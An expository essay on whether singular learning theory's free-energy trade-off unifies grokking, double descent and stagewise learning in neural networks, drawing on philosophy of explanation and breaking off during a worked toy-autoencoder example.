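# Singular learning theory's claims to unify grokking, double descent and stagewise learning

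## The three phenomena and the theory said to connect them

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a mathematical theory of how statistical models learn from data when many settings of their parameters give the same predictions. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed it since the early 2000s using algebraic geometry, the branch of mathematics that studies solutions of polynomial equations. Neural networks are models of this kind, and since about 2020 a small community of researchers has used the theory to study how they change as they learn. Some of them think that a single trade-off between how well a solution fits the data and how complex it is, in a certain geometric sense, underlies several patterns in deep learning that otherwise look unrelated, including grokking, double descent and stagewise development.

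A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, a score for how badly the network predicts its training examples. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeatedly takes a small batch of examples and changes the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch. The aim is to predict unseen examples well, which researchers measure on a separate test set. In the textbook picture, test error falls while the network learns real regularities and rises once it starts to memorise the training examples. Grokking and double descent both contradict this picture. Stagewise development concerns what happens inside the network while the error falls, which the picture doesn't describe.

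### Three curves

Grokking is when a network starts to perform well on test data long after it has fitted its training data. The usual setting is modular addition, where the network is given two whole numbers a and b below some prime p and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. There are only p² possible questions, so an experimenter can train the network on some of them and test it on the rest. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) describe how the training loss drops to nearly zero early, while the network keeps failing the test questions for a long time before its test performance abruptly improves. The improvement looks more abrupt in the best-known plot of grokking because that plot puts training steps on a logarithmic scale. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, points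 out in *Embryology of AI*, his interview with two leading advocates of SLT, that the apparently sudden improvement in that plot takes up roughly the last 90 per cent of the training time.

In double descent, test error falls, rises and then falls again. This can happen as a model gets larger or as it trains for longer. Small networks improve as they grow, get worse as they approach the size at which they can just about fit every training example, and improve again beyond it. That size is called the interpolation threshold. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates the effect with image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with 15 per cent of the labels deliberately wrong. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) shows it over training time, with 20 per cent of the labels wrong. In convolutional networks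 above a certain width, test error fell, rose and fell again during training. In narrower networks, it did not come back down within 4,000 passes through the data.

The third version of double descent plots test error against the number of training examples, n. It matters most here because SLT is a theory about growing samples. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) describes this effect in ordinary linear regression with a large, fixed number d of input variables. Test error falls with the first examples, climbs to a peak near n = d, and then falls again. At the peak, the model has just enough freedom to fit all n points exactly, and the fit that does so usually has extreme coefficients. However, *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear when researchers scale up language models or vision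 transformers, and that ordinary practices such as early stopping may be the reason.

Stagewise development is learning that falls into distinct periods, each with its own change in behaviour or internal structure. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer language model, with about three million parameters, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. The loss curve slopes down with little visible structure, but the local learning coefficient, a measure of the geometry around the current parameters, rises and falls with short plateaus in between. These plateaus divide training into five periods. In the first, the model learns which tokens tend to follow which, and in the second, it learns common longer phrases. Over the third and fourth, it forms an induction circuit,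 a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came next.

### Regular and singular models

In a model that predicts y = abx plus random noise, only the product of the two parameters, a and b, affects the predictions. The settings a = 2, b = 3 and a = 1, b = 6 therefore define the same model, so no amount of data can distinguish between them.

Classical statistics mostly deals with models that have no such redundancy. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definition, in which a model is regular if different parameters always give different distributions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. That matrix measures how strongly the predictions respond to a small change of the parameters in each direction, and "positive definite" means that a small change in any direction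 affects the predictions. A model that fails either condition is singular.

The straight line y = ax + b is a regular model because any change in slope or intercept changes the line. The model y = abx is not regular, because different values of a and b can give the same line and the model's Fisher matrix is never invertible. If x and the noise each have a mean square of 1, the matrix has rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²), so its determinant is a²b² − a²b² = 0 for all a and b.

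If y does not actually depend on x, every setting with ab = 0 is perfect. These settings form the a-axis and the b-axis, which cross at the origin. Away from the origin, there is one direction along which the parameters can move without making the predictions worse. At the origin, changing either a or b alone has no effect, but changing both makes the predictions wrong. If the true value of ab were 1 instead, the perfect settings would form a smooth curve, and near any point on it ab could serve as one ordinary parameter.

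Real networks have plenty of redundancy. The common ReLU unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, so doubling the weights going in and halving the weights going out leaves the network's output unchanged. Daniel Murfet, an algebraic geometer and co-founder of Timaeus, a non-profit that works on SLT, says in AXRP's 2024 podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that such symmetries are enough to make a network singular, but are the boring part. He is more interested in how redundancy varies across the space of possible weights, where one way of solving a problem may leave many more directions free than another.

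### Counting parameters by volume

Counting the directions in which the loss curves upwards at a solution can give the wrong number of effective parameters for y = abx. At the origin of the cross, the loss grows like a²b², so all its second derivatives vanish and the count is zero. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, an introductory post, rejects the method for this reason, since a model with zero effective parameters would have predictions that never change, and this model's predictions do change.

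Watanabe's theory counts volume instead. Write L(w) for the population loss at the parameter setting w: the average loss over everything the data source could produce, as opposed to the sample in hand. Pick a small tolerance ε and ask how much of parameter space has a loss within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume behaves like

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, c is a constant, and the multiplicity m is a positive integer that adds only a logarithmic correction.

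In a regular model with d parameters, the loss near its minimum is bowl-shaped, a sum of d squares. The parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill an ellipsoid whose radii grow as √ε, so its volume grows as (√ε)^d, or ε^(d/2). That makes λ equal to d/2. Directions in which the loss is constant don't add to λ. In Murfet's example in AXRP, the loss has ten parameters but is a sum of only eight squares, so λ is 4.

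When y = abx and there is no true dependence on x, the loss exceeds its minimum by a²b²/2. Within the square where a and b both lie between −1 and 1, the area with an excess below ε is 4δ(1 + log 1/δ), where δ = √(2ε). This area scales as √ε times a logarithm, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. A regular model with two parameters would have λ = 1. By this count, y = abx has one effective parameter, and the crossing at the origin affects only the logarithm.

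Stronger degeneracy lowers the exponent further. Lau and colleagues compare the bowl w₁² + w₂², with λ = 1, to the loss w₁²w₂⁴, with λ = 1/4. If the tolerance becomes 10,000 times stricter, the low-loss region shrinks by a factor of 10,000 for the bowl but only 10 for the other loss.

A network's loss landscape may have many solutions with different geometry around each, so most work on training uses the local learning coefficient (LLC), which is the same exponent calculated for the neighbourhood of one solution w₀. Lau and colleagues also describe the LLC as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the solution each time one halves an already small error. A low LLC means "simple" in this technical sense, which may not match the judgement of a person who examines the network's algorithm.

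The coefficient λ does not change under a smooth relabelling of the parameters, whereas the usual curvature-based measures of flatness do, as Cullen and colleagues point out. In singular models, λ cannot exceed d/2 if the prior gives some weight to the degenerate points. This condition matters because λ is at least d/2 under Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice in statistics that vanishes at singularities, as Watanabe (2024) notes in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*.

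### Free energy and prediction error

Bayesian learning updates a probability distribution over all parameter settings instead of training a single network. The distribution starts as the prior, and each new example shifts probability towards the settings that predicted it well. The distribution after n examples is the posterior. The marginal likelihood of a region of parameter space is the sum of prior weight times fit over the settings in it, and the region's free energy is the negative logarithm of that sum. Regions with lower free energy hold more posterior probability.

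Watanabe's central result gives the free energy for large n. For a region whose best solution is w₀, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, state it in a form that amounts to

Fₙ = n·Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n + lower-order terms.

Here n is the number of examples, Lₙ(w₀) is the average loss of w₀ on those examples, and λ is the LLC at w₀. The lower-order terms are −(m − 1) log log n and a remainder that stays bounded as n grows. The remainder includes the effect of the region's prior weight.

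The λ log n term follows more or less directly from the volume formula. After n examples, a setting whose loss exceeds the best by much more than 1/n has lost nearly all its weight. The remaining weight is roughly the volume V(1/n), which shrinks as n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of n^(−λ) is λ log n. In a regular model the term becomes (d/2) log n, the complexity penalty in the Bayesian information criterion.

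Suppose region α holds a simple, inaccurate solution and region β a complex, accurate one, with a loss lower by 0.01 and an LLC higher by 2. Researchers loosely call such regions phases. If we ignore lower-order terms, β has more posterior probability than α once 0.01n exceeds 2 log n. The critical sample size is therefore a little under 1,500 examples. At n = 1,000 the odds are about 45 to 1 in favour of α, and at n = 2,000 they are about 120 to 1 in favour of β. This switch is a Bayesian phase transition. It does not occur in a regular model, whose posterior just tightens around one point.

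When two regions fit equally well, the loss terms cancel, and the region with the lower LLC is more probable by a factor of n raised to the LLC gap. With a gap of 2 and n = 1,000, the odds are about a million to one.

The same coefficient governs prediction. The expected Bayes generalisation error after n examples is

L(w₀) + λ/n + terms smaller than 1/n,

where w₀ is now the best setting available. "Bayes" means that the prediction averages over all parameter settings, weighted by the posterior, and the error is the expected loss of that averaged prediction on a fresh example. There is a short route from the free energy to this formula. As Watanabe explains, the expected loss on the next example equals the expected growth in free energy from adding it, and λ log(n + 1) − λ log n is about λ/n.

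Watanabe also warns that the region with the lowest free energy may not predict best. Complexity adds λ(log n)/n per example to the free energy but only λ/n to the prediction error. With the numbers above, a posterior confined to β would predict better from about n = 200, but nearly all the probability stays in α until n approaches 1,500.

These formulas rest on several conditions. The examples must be independent draws from the same distribution, the loss must be a negative log likelihood and a suitably smooth (analytic) function of the parameters, and the prior must give positive weight to the neighbourhood of w₀. The solution w₀ must minimise the population loss within its region, so λ is a property of the population loss, which is never observed directly. The formulas hold as n goes to infinity, but phases are always compared at finite n. Chen and colleagues call this a fundamental tension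 and settle it by experiment for their own small system. Most importantly, the formulas describe a Bayesian posterior, and their derivation does not involve SGD.

### Estimating the coefficient in a network

Algebra yields the exact LLC only for fairly simple models, so for most networks researchers estimate it. The estimator that Lau and colleagues introduced is

λ̂(w₀) = nβ · [ average of Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w₀) ],

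where the average runs over settings w drawn near w₀ with probability proportional to exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w₀‖²). The idea is to jostle the parameters and see how much the loss suffers. In a degenerate spot many nudges cost nothing, so the average loss barely rises and the estimate comes out low. The number β, which they set to 1/log n, controls how closely the draws stick to low loss, and γ keeps them in the neighbourhood. A bowl makes a good check. With a weak enough γ, each squared direction adds 1/2 to the estimate and each free direction adds next to nothing, which gives d/2 for a regular model, as it should. The draws come from a procedure much like SGD with added random noise and a pull back towards w₀.

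In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) recovered the correct values of the coefficient in deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters, for which theory gives the exact answer. For ordinary networks, Murfet trusts changes in the estimate more than the value itself. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) applies the same formula to transformer language models.

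### What the proponents claim

The application to training began in 2023 as a research agenda called developmental interpretability. Jesse Hoogland, the other founder of Timaeus in the podcast interview, argues that a network with billions of parameters may be easier to understand through the list of changes that produced it, if that list is short enough. He draws on SLT to suggest phase transitions as the unit of change. The agenda included the conjecture that most of the sudden changes people had seen during training were phase transitions in the Bayesian sense.

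Chen and colleagues state a more careful version of the claim. They define a dynamical transition as a move by SGD from the neighbourhood of one critical point of the loss, where the surface is level in every direction, to the neighbourhood of another. They grant that dynamical and Bayesian transitions need not be connected, but hypothesize that when a dynamical transition does occur, a Bayesian transition exists between the same two phases.

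In The Cognitive Revolution, Hoogland and Murfet sort the changes that occur in training into two types. A type A transition lowers the loss and raises the LLC, as the network learns something new and becomes more complex. They regard this as ordinary learning. A type B transition lowers the LLC at roughly constant loss, as the network replaces a complicated solution with a simpler one that does just as well. Their example is grokking, where the complicated solution is memorising the answers. Murfet describes the principle underlying both types as "you should decrease the free energy". A type A transition does this by lowering the loss term, and a type B transition by lowering the complexity term.

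That is a broad claim, but its proponents hedge it. Murfet calls grokking a strange phenomenon and thinks people have read too much into it. He says it can happen only at the very bottom of the loss landscape, where several perfect solutions of different complexity are available, and he finds it hard to pin down the exact conditions for a type B transition. He offers a possible explanation of double descent but says nobody has yet studied it systematically with SLT. He also doesn't expect large models to show hundreds of clean steps in their loss curves. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, a post that introduces the learning coefficient, likewise says transitions in larger models are probably common but "hidden". The scheme therefore gives an account of stagewise development and grokking that can be held with some confidence, but hardly any account of double descent.

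### Three readings of the claim

The phrase "underlying principle" can bear at least three meanings, and they commit their holder to very different things.

The claim could mean that the three phenomena share a mechanism, which is competition between regions with different free energies. On this reading, stages begin and networks grok because another region has come to have a lower free energy than the current one, and the same competition produces the bump in double descent. This view needs to explain how SGD, which never computes a free energy, comes to follow one. Murfet sketches a partial answer in the interview. He says that a point dropped at random into the landscape will most likely land somewhere broad and degenerate, because such places take up more volume. Degeneracy would then favour simple solutions without an added complexity penalty. This makes it plausible that simple solutions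 are easy to find early on, but it does not yet predict when a network will leave one solution for another.

Unification could instead mean a common selection principle that does not specify the mechanisms. Free energy would rank the available solutions, and something else would determine whether and when training reaches the better one. Cullen and colleagues explicitly take this position on grokking. They use the LLC to compare the memorising solution with the generalising one, attribute the move between them to optimisation dynamics, and decline to equate sample size with training time. If the phenomena share only this principle, a network might leave a plateau for one reason and grok for another, and the ranking would still hold in both cases.

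Unification could also mean a common vocabulary. Training pushes the loss down, so most lasting changes in a network either lower the loss or leave it about the same. If the loss falls and the LLC rises, the change is type A. If the loss stays about the same and the LLC falls, it is type B. If both fall, free energy falls too. Because these labels fit nearly every lasting change after the fact, they cannot show that grokking and stagewise learning have a common cause. They may still be useful, as the LLC plateaus are for deciding where in a training run to look. The free energy formula is easier to test than the labels. At n = 1,000, a change that raises the LLC by 2 lowers the free energy only if it cuts the loss by about 0.014 or more. To check this for a network in the middle of training, one must first decide what n is.

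## When unifying several phenomena explains them

A theory can cover several phenomena without explaining any of them. For example, "things change until they settle down" describes both grokking and cooling soup, but doesn't explain why either happens. Free energy might give grokking, double descent and stagewise learning a shared mechanism, a common principle or only a vocabulary. Judging which requires a way to tell whether a theory explains the phenomena it covers. Philosophers of science have worked on this problem since the 1970s. They have not agreed on a definition of explanation, but their arguments provide some usable tests.

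### Fewer facts to take for granted

The kinetic theory treats a gas as molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. From this, physicists can derive the Boyle-Charles law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, argued that if the theory did only this, it would replace one brute fact with another. But the same premises also yield Graham's law of diffusion and the heat capacities of gases, so physicists need to accept only one fact instead of three. Friedman took this reduction to be the essence of scientific explanation. On his view the remaining fact can be strange, so it is no objection to SLT that algebraic geometry is less familiar than a training curve.

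Counting facts is difficult because anyone can join Boyle's law, Graham's law and Kepler's laws with "and" and call the result a single law. Friedman proposed that a statement counts as several if it splits into parts that a person could have good grounds to accept without having good grounds to accept the whole. The joined-up law splits this way, because experiments on gases support Boyle's law but give no evidence about planets. A law then explains its consequences if it can replace a larger number of independently acceptable statements. Friedman admitted that he had nothing very illuminating to say about what makes one statement acceptable independently of another, and his definition later proved to have technical problems. The joined-up law is still a useful warning that a theory needing one special assumption for grokking and another for double descent may be two separate theories with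 one name.

### Few patterns, strictly applied

Kitcher (1989), in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, counted patterns of argument instead of facts. A pattern is a template with blanks, rules for filling the blanks, and a note of which lines are premises and which follow from them. In his simplest example, Mendel's genetics, a geneticist names two versions of a gene, A and a, and says which trait each combination produces. The geneticist then assigns a combination to every individual in a family tree, assumes that each parent passes on each of its two versions with probability 1/2, and calculates the expected traits of the offspring. If A is dominant and both parents are Aa, three quarters of the offspring should show A's trait. The same template works for other traits and species.

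On this account, a set of patterns unifies well if it is small but yields many conclusions, and if its patterns are stringent, meaning hard to fill in correctly. Kitcher also required completeness, so a person who uses a pattern to explain the path of Mars must also accept the path it gives for Venus. Someone who uses free energy to explain why a network moves to a simpler solution, but cites the optimiser when it doesn't, would break this rule.

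Stringency matters because a loose enough template fits everything. The worst case, "α, therefore α", derives every truth from itself. In *Explanatory Unification* (1981), Kitcher tried to exclude such cases by rejecting any pattern that would yield every sentence if one relaxed the instructions for filling it in. He wrote that the non-logical vocabulary in such a pattern is "idling".

Gijsbers's thesis *Explanation and determination* (2011), which includes a revised version of his 2007 article on the subject, shows that the rule allows some arguments that don't explain and excludes some that do. It allows "α is bigger than the moon, therefore α is bigger than the moon", because every way of filling the blank produces a sentence about size. It excludes ordinary logical inference, which sometimes does explain. For example, a rose may be red because John planted it and John plants only red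 roses. Although the formal rule fails, the worry behind it is sound, and one can ask of any theory full of technical terms whether its conclusions would change if those terms were replaced with others.

### Where unification and explanation come apart

Even a genuine unification can fail to explain. A flagpole's height and the position of the sun explain the length of the flagpole's shadow. We can also calculate the height from the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Kitcher thought that counting patterns of argument would account for this difference. A single pattern, which starts from how an object was made and what has happened to it since, gives the sizes of all objects, so adding a pattern that derives sizes from shadows would yield no new conclusions. Gijsbers replies that the same pattern can be run backwards, from an object's final state to its earlier ones. The known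 fundamental laws work equally well in both directions of time, so with full information the backward pattern yields as much as the forward one. We therefore cannot distinguish causes from effects by counting patterns.

He also imagines a town whose only surviving record is a list of residents, with their clubs and whether they were bald. Every member of the Rotary club was bald. If the club was large, the rule "Rotary members are bald" unifies the list by summarising much of it, but it doesn't explain why John, a member, was bald.

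A related complaint, which *Explanatory unification and conceptualization* (2015) lists among the main criticisms of the approach, is that unification alone may not distinguish explanation from ordering or classification. The periodic table sorted elements by how they behave long before the theory of electron shells explained why they behave that way. As Kitcher recounts it, bonds form when atoms transfer or share electrons to complete their outermost shells, and noble gases do not ordinarily form compounds because their outermost shells are already full. The periodic table was valuable before this explanation existed, and classifying training changes by their loss and LLC could likewise be valuable without explaining them.

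An explanation also doesn't have to unify anything. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz gives the example of seeing your colleague Peter fall past the window of your third-floor office and learning that the fire brigade is testing a new jumping sheet. Schurz held that the premises of an explanation must be less in need of explanation than the thing they explain. Gijsbers answers that the test is no less surprising than the fall. If the test makes the fall almost certain, the fall must be at least nearly as probable as the test. Yet the test explains the fall. By the same reasoning, a mechanism that accounted only for grokking could be a good explanation of it.

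Gijsbers concludes that unifying power matters to explanation only to the extent that it gives a reason to believe the explanation. This leaves open how it could give such a reason.

### Facts that carry information about each other

Myrvold (2016), in *On the Evidential Import of Unification*, distinguishes two senses of "unification". A theory may give several phenomena a common origin, or it may make facts about one phenomenon informative about another. Myrvold argues that if people revise their beliefs by the rules of probability, only the second kind adds to the evidence for a theory. He developed his account of the second kind in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification* (2003), with the motion of the planets as his main example.

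Seen from Earth, Mars drifts around the sky against the stars, but every so often it stops, goes backwards for a while and then resumes. It takes 1.88 years to go round, and the reversals come 2.14 years apart. In Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy, Mars moves on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels along a larger one. In the simplest version of this scheme, the two circles turn at unrelated speeds, so the time Mars takes to go round doesn't determine how often it reverses, which could have been almost anything.

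In Copernicus's system, Mars appears to go backwards when the Earth overtakes it. Mars takes 1.88 years to circle the Sun, so it completes about 0.53 of a circuit each year while the Earth completes one. The Earth therefore gains about 0.47 of a circuit each year and overtakes Mars about every 2.14 years. Mars's orbital period and the time between its backward motions can each be calculated from the other.

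Myrvold measures the information that a fact p carries about a fact q by

I(q, p) = log₂ [ P(q | p) / P(q) ],

where P(q | p) is the probability of q once p is known. Suppose an astronomer who has not yet measured either number thinks each has a 1 in 100 chance of coming out as it does. Under Copernicus's theory, learning the first number raises the probability of the second from 1/100 to 1, so it carries log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Under the bare Ptolemaic theory, it carries none. The chance of getting both numbers right is 1 in 100 for Copernicus and 1 in 10,000 for bare Ptolemy. Together the two numbers favour Copernicus by 100 to 1, although neither number alone favours either theory.

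On this account, the degree to which a theory unifies two facts is the amount by which assuming the theory increases the information they carry about each other. Myrvold proves that the support the two facts jointly give a theory is the sum of the support from each fact alone and this increase. The result does not assume that nature is simple. This matters because Copernicus's full system was hardly simpler than Ptolemy's. The historian Thomas Kuhn counted more than thirty circles in each.

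Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth, links the two numbers just as tightly as Copernicus's does. The evidence therefore supports the claim both systems share, that the planets' orbits are centred on the Sun, but cannot show whether the Earth moves. Similarly, a strong link in SLT between two learning phenomena could support a common principle and leave the mechanism open.

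The other feature is that the link appears only while the theory still has values left to be measured. A version of Copernicus's system with every period already filled in predicts both numbers outright, so learning one adds nothing to the prediction of the other. One therefore has to judge whether a theory unifies phenomena before putting in the measured values.

Newton's theory of gravity shows how much freedom a theory can have before the link between phenomena disappears. If a single force pulls all the planets towards the Sun and varies as some power of the distance, that power determines both how their orbits turn and how their periods depend on distance. With a power of −2, the far point of a nearly circular orbit stays in place, and a planet's period grows as its distance to the power 3/2. With a power of −2.1, the far point would advance by about 19 degrees on every circuit, and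 the period would grow as the distance to the power 1.55. We can therefore predict how periods depend on distance from the fact that the far points stay in place. If Newton had allowed the force to be any function of distance, with none more likely than another, one planet's orbit would have given no information about the others.

Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid (2025), in *Unification and Surprise*, argue that Myrvold works with too narrow an idea of what counts as evidence. *Unity As An Epistemic Virtue* raises the more technical objection that a measure of unity should not change when someone rewrites a theory or its evidence in logically equivalent form, whereas measures based on probabilities or argument patterns do change. In the Mars case, if an astronomer records both numbers as a single fact, there are no longer two facts that can provide information about each other. The total support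 for Copernicus stays the same, since it depends only on everything the astronomer has observed, but the amount that counts as unification changes. This is a minor problem for the learning phenomena, because researchers described grokking and double descent separately and measure them in different ways.

### Theories fitted after the fact

Ptolemy knew that the planets' epicycles move in time with the Sun, and his actual system, unlike the bare scheme, builds this in. With that condition, his theory connects the two numbers for Mars as well as Copernicus's does.

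Myrvold replies that adding the condition lowers the theory's initial probability, because before the measurements nobody had much reason to expect the epicycles to follow the Sun. If the astronomer in the example gave the condition a 1 in 100 chance, the improved theory starts with a hundredth of the bare theory's probability. It then gains a factor of 100 by getting the second number right, and ends up with the same probability as the bare theory. Copernicus's theory implies the connection without an added condition, so it avoids this initial reduction. Someone who initially thought a moving Earth wildly improbable could still reject the theory, but should admit that the connection counts in its favour.

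Philosophers say a theory accommodates an observation if a scientist used that observation to build the theory, and predicts it if the observation fits the theory but played no part in building it. Most people feel that prediction supports a theory more strongly. *State of the field*, a 2013 review of the debate, includes the example of a scientist who passes off results she already had as a prediction. This looks like cheating, plausibly because she claims more support for her theory than she has.

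It is less obvious why it should matter whether the theory or the data came first, since both are the same either way. Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), suggest that the danger is overfitting, where a theory matches accidents of the data and so does worse on new data. On their hypothesis, accommodation is a defective method only when the scientist does nothing to guard against overfitting. That seems a fair standard for work on SLT, much of which sets out to explain effects that were already well known. Suppose a researcher knows when a network grokked and adjusts the settings of the LLC estimator until the estimate drops at that moment. The drop is then weak evidence. If she instead fixes the settings on one network and then finds a drop at the right moment in twenty others, the evidence is much stronger, even though everyone already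 knew that the twenty had grokked.

### Explaining without a common cause

The examples so far have mostly involved causes, such as molecules, forces and the motion of the Earth, but SLT's main results are theorems. Kitcher points out that unification can also explain things in mathematics, where there are no causes. His example is group theory, which studies sets with an operation that can always be undone, such as the integers under addition or the rotations of a square. In every group, if ab = ac then b = c, because one can undo a on both sides. This argument covers both the four rotations of a square and the infinitely many integers. Mathematicians could use other axioms that work only for finite groups, but they would then need different arguments for infinite ones.

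The same thing can happen with facts about the world. Opinion polls and repeated weighings on a laboratory balance become more accurate at the same rate as observations are added. Suppose each observation has an independent random error with variance σ². Variances of independent errors add, so the sum of n observations has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n gives the average and divides the variance by n², so the average has variance σ²/n. Its typical error is therefore σ/√n, which halves when the number of observations quadruples.

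Voters and balances have no relevant cause in common. Both meet the conditions of the same theorem, and this explains their shared rate because the rate changes when the conditions fail. For example, if every pair of errors in a poll has a correlation of 0.01, perhaps because one interviewer influences all the answers, the variance of the average never falls below 0.01σ². The typical error then stays above 0.1σ, however many people the pollster asks.

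A theorem of this kind unifies phenomena only in a limited way. A successful poll does not make the formula more credible, since it was already proved. Nor does it show that the errors of a balance are independent, which someone has to check separately. Watanabe's free energy formula is likewise already proved for Bayesian posteriors that meet its conditions. Using it to explain grokking, double descent and stagewise learning requires evidence that each meets those conditions, or comes close enough for the formula to govern what happens.

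### Four tests

These arguments suggest four tests for a claim of unification. A claim that the phenomena share a mechanism should pass all four. A claim that they share a principle has to pass at least the first two for whatever the principle covers, such as which solution prevails. A shared vocabulary can be convenient even if it passes none of them.

Under Friedman's and Kitcher's accounts, the test is whether each phenomenon can be derived from the same premises. In SLT, the premises are the free energy formula and its conditions. The phenomenon itself must follow from them, such as the long delay before a network groks or the peak in test error in double descent. Showing that the network's final solution has a low free energy is not enough. An extra premise added for only one phenomenon counts against the unification, for the same reason that the joined-up law did.

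To pass the test of constraint, a theory must rule something out. Newton's single power law rules out every other way that force could depend on distance. The free energy formula also passes for Bayesian learning. When n is large, it allows more data to move the posterior from a simple, inaccurate solution to a complex, accurate one, but not back. A Bayesian experiment that found the reverse would count against the theory or show that its conditions had failed. The labels "type A" and "type B" rule out far less than the formula does.

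Myrvold contributed the idea of mutual support, in which learning about one phenomenon changes what to expect of another. SLT contains one link as tight as Newton's, because the same λ sets both the complexity penalty in the free energy and the excess prediction error. If the free energy's growth shows that λ is 10, the excess Bayes error should be about 0.01 at 1,000 examples and half that at 2,000. A unified theory of the learning phenomena needs links like this between, for example, the LLCs of the solutions in a network that groks and the test error of a network that shows double descent.

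The last test is intervention, or checking whether changing the proposed factor changes the outcome. Raising a flagpole lengthens its shadow, but lengthening the shadow by casting it over sloping ground doesn't change the pole. Friedman mentions the barometer, which lets people predict a storm without understanding why it comes. An LLC estimate could likewise fall whenever a network simplifies but have nothing to do with why it simplifies.

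The free energy formula predicts the effect of an intervention. In the earlier example of regions α and β, the switch to the accurate solution came at a little under 1,500 examples. If an experimenter doubled the LLC gap and kept the loss gap the same, the switch should move to about 3,200. This is hard to do cleanly in a real network, because changing the width or training method usually also changes the loss and the speed of learning. But a claim about mechanism needs this sort of evidence. Astronomers could not choose between Copernicus and Tycho on mutual support alone, and they could not stop the Earth to see whether Mars still went backwards. Researchers can do experiments of this kind on small networks, because they can change nearly everything about them and train them again.

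## A toy autoencoder that learns in steps

A Bayesian phase transition happens as the number of examples grows, whereas a training run changes with the number of steps. To compare the two, researchers need a network that learns in stages under SGD but is small enough that they can list its solutions and sample its posterior. Chen and colleagues found one with only 18 parameters, and it offers the best available chance to connect SLT's Bayesian theory with training.

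### Six inputs in a plane

An autoencoder tries to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrower layer. This one takes six numbers, compresses them to two and rebuilds the six. Elhage and colleagues introduced the design in 2022 as a toy model of superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The output is

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where W is a matrix with two rows and six columns, and b is a list of six biases. Each column of W is an arrow in the plane that stands for one input. In every example, one input chosen at random has a value between 0 and 1, and the other five are zero. The loss is the squared difference between input and output, summed over the six outputs and averaged over examples.

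An input reappears at each output in proportion to the dot product of their arrows. Arrows at right angles don't interfere, and arrows further apart produce a negative signal, which the ReLU turns into zero. Four arrows in a square can therefore store four inputs perfectly, but this leaves out the other two. Each omitted input adds 1/18 to the loss, so the square has a loss of 1/9, or about 0.111.

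In a regular pentagon, neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart and interfere a little. The best pentagon has arrows of length 1.17 and biases of −0.28. An input of 1 comes back as 1.09, and 0.14 leaks into each of the two neighbouring outputs. The loss is about 0.069, mostly from the sixth input, which the pentagon ignores. A hexagon stores all six inputs, and although the leak into each neighbour rises to 0.25, the loss falls to about 0.048.

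Chen and colleagues proved that these polygons are critical points of the population loss, and they catalogued 18 kinds. Many are squares with one or more "dead" corners, whose biases are so negative that their outputs are always zero. The kinds also differ in the bias for an input without an arrow. A negative bias makes the output zero, while a bias of 1/12 makes it 1/12, which is a slightly better guess because it is the input's average value. The pentagon with a bias of 1/12 for its sixth input is called the 5⁺-gon.

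| Solution | Loss L | Learning coefficient λ | Prior term c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon (5-gon) | 0.06874 | 7 | 3.62 |
| 5⁺-gon | 0.06180 | 8.5 | 3.63 |
| Hexagon (6-gon) | 0.04819 | 8.5 | 6.38 |

Each of these values of λ is half the number of directions in which a small change increases the loss. For the hexagon, that is 17 of the 18 directions, because only rotating the whole figure leaves the loss unchanged, so λ is 8.5. The pentagon has three more free directions, because its sixth arrow can be any short arrow and its sixth bias any sufficiently negative number. That leaves 14, so λ is 7. In the 5⁺-gon, the sixth arrow must have length zero and its bias must be exactly 1/12, so λ goes back up to 8.5.

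The easy count also means that these polygons don't test the most distinctive part of SLT. Near each of them, the best settings form a smooth surface, and the loss rises quadratically in every direction away from it. Chen and colleagues note that methods simpler than Watanabe's are enough in such cases. The squares don't meet the conditions of the free energy formula, because the loss is not analytic there (its second derivatives depend on the direction of approach). For the squares in the six-input model, Chen and colleagues had to estimate λ numerically.

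### When the posterior should switch

The free energy formula gives the sample size at which the posterior should switch between two phases, α and β. Put the prior and the other lower-order terms into a constant c for each phase, and write ΔL, Δλ and Δc for the value at β minus the value at α. The two free energies are equal when

nΔL + Δλ log n + Δc = 0.

The posterior prefers α when the left side is positive and β when it is negative. If we ignore the constants for a moment, the condition becomes

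n / log n = −Δλ / ΔL.

For n of 3 or more, the left side is positive and grows with n. If β has the lower loss, ΔL is negative, so the right side is positive only when Δλ is positive. A switch to a solution with lower loss therefore requires a higher λ. If β had both a lower loss and a lower λ, it would have more posterior mass at every sample size, so there would be no switch.

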